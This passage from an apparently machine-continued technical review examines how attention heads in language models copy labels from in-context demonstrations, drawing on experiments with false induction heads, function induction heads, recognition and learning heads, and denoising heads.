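Liu also argues that false induction heads can't explain the results, however many there are. In one experiment, each demonstration had a nonsense label, either "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" or "orb". No single label dominated the prompt, yet four models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on these five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu reasons that a head that copies a particular misleading token would have no single token to copy here. On this view, the model treats the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers.

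But a head can copy several labels at once. If it attends to eight labels, it promotes all of them, and several heads that promote different labels most strongly would spread the probability further. Gao and Gao's Llama model also usually predicted one of the prompt's labels when none of them repeated.

The arrangement of the labels allows a more specific test. With eight demonstrations and five label words, three of the words appear twice. A head that copies in proportion to its attention should favour those three, other things being equal. Liu reports that frequency and position affect the probabilities, as expected from copying. The figure of 8% to 13% per label doesn't show whether the repeated words are favoured, because it matches the total divided by five.

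Liu also cites Halawi and colleagues' experiment with the labels "A" and "B", where false demonstrations had a weaker effect, as a sign that their heads need a coherent target. But each class had its own letter, so a class-matching head had as clear a target as with "Positive" and "Negative". Unlike those words, the letters had no ordinary meaning.

The low probability of "dog" is also weak evidence that the nonsense labels suppressed it. In Liu's four-label test, three models gave the correct animal a probability of at most 0.2% when the prompt had no demonstrations, although they ranked it above the other three animals at least 80% of the time. Without examples, little in the prompt indicates that a one-word label comes next. The probability of "dog" may therefore have been low already, and the demonstrations may only have raised the probabilities of the nonsense labels. Comparing the probabilities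 of "dog" and "cat" would show whether the model still recognised the animal.

Nor is the list of possible answers closed. Liu removed "dog" from the four-label demonstrations and left "cat", "bird" and "fish". The probability of "dog" fell, but not to zero in any of the three models:

| Model | "dog" among the labels | "dog" left out | Accuracy when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 32.7% | 3.5% | 1% |
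| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.3% | 34.5% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.0% | 40.9% | 46% |

Two of the models still chose "dog" for nearly half of the dogs without having seen that label. The demonstrated labels seem to raise the probability of related words as well as their own. False induction heads may not explain all of this, but the nonsense-label experiment doesn't rule them out.

### How much one head can add

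A more general argument against a handful of responsible heads comes from the size of their outputs. Each head adds its own amount to the margin, and Gao and Gao derive an upper limit for the direct contribution of head *i*:

contribution(*i*) ≤ m_i · ‖W_OV · Δv‖ · ‖w‖ / ρ.

Here m_i is the share of the head's attention on the matching labels, and Δv is the difference between what the head can copy from each of the two labels. W_OV is the matrix the head copies through, w is the direction in the output step that separates the two labels, and ρ is the factor the final normalisation divides by. The amount a head can add to the margin is limited by how much it attends and how strongly it writes. If no head can add more than β to a margin of size M, at least M/β heads must contribute.

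In Qwen3-4B, no head directly added more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Four heads could be enough to shift the margin by 1.3 nats when the query's class changes, because each can swing from −0.2 to +0.2. In practice, half of such a shift took 14 heads in Qwen and 8 in SmolLM3, while 80% of it took 46 heads in Qwen and 45 in SmolLM3.

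The limit of 0.2 nats was measured in only one model, and heads in other models seem to contribute more. The two heads that Liu zeroed in Pythia-1B each accounted for about 0.8 logits of the preference for "cat", if Liu scaled their outputs in the same way. Pythia-1B has 128 heads, compared with Qwen's 1,152, so fewer heads can contribute. In the off-by-one sums that Ye and colleagues studied, one head in Gemma 2 produced 27% of the difference between ordinary and shifted sums. That difference was 8.4 logits in one evaluation, which would make the head's share about 2.3 logits.

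The limit also covers only what a head writes directly into the answer. A head that changes where later heads attend can affect the margin by more than its own output. Gao and Gao write that their bound rules out a single responsible head, but this holds only for direct contributions.

They also tested whether single heads are only too weak, in which case amplifying a few should make up for the rest. Doubling the outputs of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats with rare words as labels, against 0.04 for three random heads. But when they removed the other seventeen readers, the margin fell by 0.89. Amplifying the three by four reduced that loss only to 0.46, and amplifying them by eight gave a worse result. The seventeen heads therefore carry some information that the three don't.

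Another prediction was less accurate. Using the same arithmetic, Gao and Gao expected that removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last six layers would reduce the average margin of 0.68 nats by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The margin fell by 0.16 nats, with an interval from a decrease of 0.56 to an increase of 0.24. They call this weak support. Later components may have compensated for the removed heads, or the shortfall may be due to chance.

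### Five heads in GPT-J

Halawi and colleagues raised GPT-J's accuracy on permuted prompts by about 8 points with only five heads. The apparent conflict with the minimum of seven heads arises mostly because the two results use different measures. Accuracy counts how many answers cross a threshold, while the seven-head minimum concerns the size of the margin.

Assume, as in the earlier example, that margins vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 nats, and that every task has two classes. An accuracy of 37.4% then corresponds to an average margin of −0.64 nats for the true label, and 45% corresponds to −0.25. To raise accuracy from 37.4% to 45%, removing the five heads has to raise the average margin by only about 0.4 nats, or 0.08 per head. At Qwen's limit of 0.2 nats per head, removing all five could raise the margin by 1 nat and accuracy by almost 20 points. The effect in GPT-J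 would exceed that limit only if the standard deviation were above about 5 nats.

Ye and colleagues' data show how strongly a threshold can magnify an effect. With 16 examples of off-by-one addition, Gemma 2 gave the shifted answer 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six heads with the same heads' outputs on ordinary sums, this fell to 0% and ordinary addition rose to 100%. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference. The six heads may still account for much less than the whole shift, because the intact model preferred the shifted answer by an average of only 1.3 logits, while on ordinary sums it preferred the ordinary answer by 7.2. To reverse the average preference, the heads had to account for only about 15% of the 8.4-logit difference between the two cases.

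The choice between zeros and averages could still matter. Ye and colleagues tried zeros, averages and outputs from matched sums on the same six heads, and all three gave the same 0% and 100%. The replacement seems to matter more when many heads are changed. Gao and Gao kept 67 named heads in Qwen and replaced over a thousand others at the end of the prompt. With averages from ordinary text, keeping the named heads preserved no more of the margin than keeping none, but with averages from similar prompts, the named heads clearly did better than random ones. Changing five of GPT-J's 448 heads is a small intervention by comparison, although the forum study of Gemma 2 found that different replacements can give opposite results even for a single head.

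The type of label makes the two findings harder to reconcile. Halawi and colleagues mostly used ordinary words such as "Positive", and Gao and Gao found that ordinary words involve more heads than arbitrary labels do. When the labels were the classes' own names, the heads Gao and Gao had identified with arbitrary labels preserved only a quarter to a half of the demonstration part of the margin. For Qwen, they had to add 110 heads to the list. If GPT-J is similar, its five heads are a small part of a large group.

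GPT-J may differ. It is older and has fewer heads, and its false induction heads might write as strongly as the largest heads in Pythia-1B or Gemma 2. Halawi and colleagues' output score can't show whether they do, because it doesn't measure how much a head contributes to the final answer.

A useful comparison would measure changes in both margin and accuracy in both models. In GPT-J, a researcher would rerun the same permuted prompts with the same five heads removed, replacing their outputs once with zeros and once with averages. In Qwen, the researcher would choose five heads by Halawi and colleagues' prefix-matching score and remove them while running prompts with permuted ordinary labels. If removing the five heads in GPT-J changes the margin by about 0.4 nats, they are probably typical members of a larger group of heads like the one in Qwen. If it changes the margin by several nats,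 GPT-J does concentrate its copying in a few heads.

### Heads that apply a rule

Ye and colleagues call the six heads in Gemma 2 "function induction heads" because they carry a rule instead of a token. The search found between three and seven similar heads in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Copying may still contribute to the task, because Mistral and Gemma 2 did better when the required answer had appeared earlier in the prompt.

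Ye and colleagues relate their task to that of Halawi and colleagues. In both, the model first works out an ordinary answer, such as the sum or the topic of a news story, and then changes it according to the demonstrations. The second step adds one to the sum or, when the labels are permuted, replaces the topic's name with another topic's name. On this view, false induction heads carry out the second step, and whether the result is an error depends on what the prompt's author intended.

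Their search also found two further groups of heads that work on false demonstrations. The first, which has eight heads in Gemma 2, may record how each worked answer differs from the ordinary sum. The second, which they call consolidation heads, has four heads in the last two layers. These attend mostly to the current position and the start of the prompt, and receive part of what the function induction heads write. They probably help settle the final answer, though this is a hypothesis.

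When Ye and colleagues disabled the other heads' contributions to the shift, the 18 heads in all three groups together reproduced 78% of the effect of the shifted examples. Adding six more heads raised this to 89%. The six function induction heads are therefore necessary for the shifted answers in this model, but not sufficient. Liu found nearly the reverse in Pythia-1B, where patching four heads was enough and zeroing two had no benefit.

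The heads also help with other tasks. Ye and colleagues tested the six heads on addition with answers that are two too high, multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted one letter forward, a cipher that shifts letters, and addition in base 8. Disabling the heads lowered performance on all four tasks, although some ability remained on the shifted questions and the cipher.

Base-8 addition gives the clearest example of a cost. In base 8 the digits run only from 0 to 7, so 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41. Gemma 2 seems to add in base 10 and then sometimes correct the result. The table shows how many of 100 sums of each kind it got right:

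| Kind of sum | All heads | Without the six heads |
|---|---|---|
| No correction needed | 93 | 100 |
| Both digits need correcting | 16 | 0 |
| Only the last digit needs correcting | 14 | 0 |

Without the six heads, the model never makes the correction. It avoids seven mistakes on the first kind of sum but no longer gets any sums of the other two kinds right.

Ye and colleagues therefore warn that zeroing false induction heads or function induction heads to make a model more truthful may damage useful abilities. Halawi and colleagues found only a small average loss with correct labels, but this doesn't rule out such damage, because the model could still get the answers from the meanings of the words. The damage would be clearer in a task such as a cipher, where the model can learn the rule only from the prompt.

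### Recognising the labels and learning the mapping

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* gives every head two scores to separate heads that recognise the possible labels from heads that learn the mapping from inputs to labels. A head's task-recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in the space spanned by the label words' vectors in the model's output matrix. Its task-learning score is how far it favours the correct label over the others, divided by its task-recognition score.

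Suppose two labels have perpendicular vectors of length one. A head that adds 2 to both labels has a recognition score of 2.83 and a learning score of zero, because it makes the model more likely to output one of the labels without favouring either. A head that adds 0.5 to the correct label and subtracts 0.5 from the other has a recognition score of 0.71 but a learning score of 1.41, the highest possible.

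Across seven datasets, removing the top recognition heads from Llama 3 8B (about 31, or 3% of all its heads) cut the share of answers that matched any label in the prompt from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it. Removing as many of the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 points, but the model still mostly answered with one of the labels.

Two changes to the prompt support the distinction. When the experimenters scrambled the letters of each input, so that no mapping remained to learn, removing the learning heads hardly mattered. When they kept the inputs but replaced the labels with tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads mattered much less than before. The second result suggests that the recognition heads depend on the kind of label used to find them, which makes it less certain that heads chosen with one set of labels are also the important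 ones for another.

Ordinary induction heads mostly resemble recognition heads. On average, the top 10% of induction heads rank at about the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning, and removing them has a similar effect to removing recognition heads. The paper uses this result to reconcile reports of induction heads that find the right label with reports of false induction heads that mislead. A head that makes every label in the prompt more likely can help a model answer in the right form without helping it much to choose the right answer.

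That description fits Liu's prompts better than permuted ones. If "cat" is the only label, a head that raises all demonstrated labels can produce the wrong answer on its own. With permuted labels, it would raise the true and false labels together. Only a head that also favours the label the demonstrations give to the query's class could explain the rise in errors that match the permutation.

The learning score can't unambiguously identify a false induction head, because it depends on which label counts as correct. A head that adds 2 to the false label and nothing to the true one has a recognition score of 2. Its learning score is +1 if the demonstrated mapping counts as correct and −1 if the ordinary meaning does. The paper's division therefore does not match Halawi and colleagues' category, and a false induction head may score high on both recognition and learning.

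The recognition heads also suggest that removing heads could do damage that Halawi and colleagues' measure could miss. Calibrated accuracy compares only the probabilities of the labels, so it might not change if removing the five heads made GPT-J more likely to continue with a line break or an unrelated word. The small loss on correct prompts shows that the model can still rank the labels, but not that it would still output one. Counting how often the most probable next word is a label, before and after the removal, would show whether it does.

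### Answers that never appear in the prompt

*Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* measured how often models give a correct label that no demonstration contains, which copying alone can't explain. The tests used eight demonstrations and six classification datasets. An answer counted as correct only if the correct label was the most probable word in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.2-1B, accuracy was 73.4% when at least one demonstration had the query's label and 14.5% when none did.

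Most of the accuracy in this test depends on seeing the label, as the copying account predicts. But accuracy without the label is 14.5%, well above the near-zero accuracy without demonstrations, so demonstrations help even when there is no correct label to copy. Liu's models also named dogs without having seen the label "dog".

The paper proposes that demonstrations also remove information. At the end of a film review, the model's internal state might support several continuations, such as a star rating, the film's genre or a judgement of its quality. Demonstrations labelled "Negative" could make the judgement stand out even if "Positive" never appears. To test this, the researchers used prompts without demonstrations to train a filter that keeps only a few dimensions of the state at the final position. Keeping 0.7% of the dimensions raised accuracy from near zero to a high level. In ordinary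 prompts with demonstrations, the model's own states moved closer to the dimensions the filter had kept.

The researchers then looked for heads whose removal weakened this concentration, and called them denoising heads. These heads attend mainly to the query's own words and rarely overlap with induction heads. The table shows accuracy in per cent after zeroing them, and after zeroing equally many random heads in the same layers:

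| Model | Correct label in the demonstrations | Intact | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | Yes | 73.4 | 56.5 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | No | 14.5 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 80.5 | 75.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 21.7 | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 76.4 | 70.3 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 23.5 | 11.6 | 26.8 |

Without these heads, Llama 3.2-1B gives almost no answers that copying couldn't produce. The larger models still give some, perhaps because the researchers searched only part of each model's layers.

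The objection applies to the claim that copying explains all learning from demonstrations. It is weaker against the claim that copying produces false answers when labels are permuted, because a permuted prompt normally contains both the true label and the false one. But the denoising heads may help explain why correct answers return after copying heads are removed. By attending to the query itself, they could make its class easier to express as a label word, regardless of the labels in the demonstrations. Removing both sets of heads and running the model on permuted prompts would test this. If the denoising heads do help, accuracy should rise less than when only the copying heads are removed.
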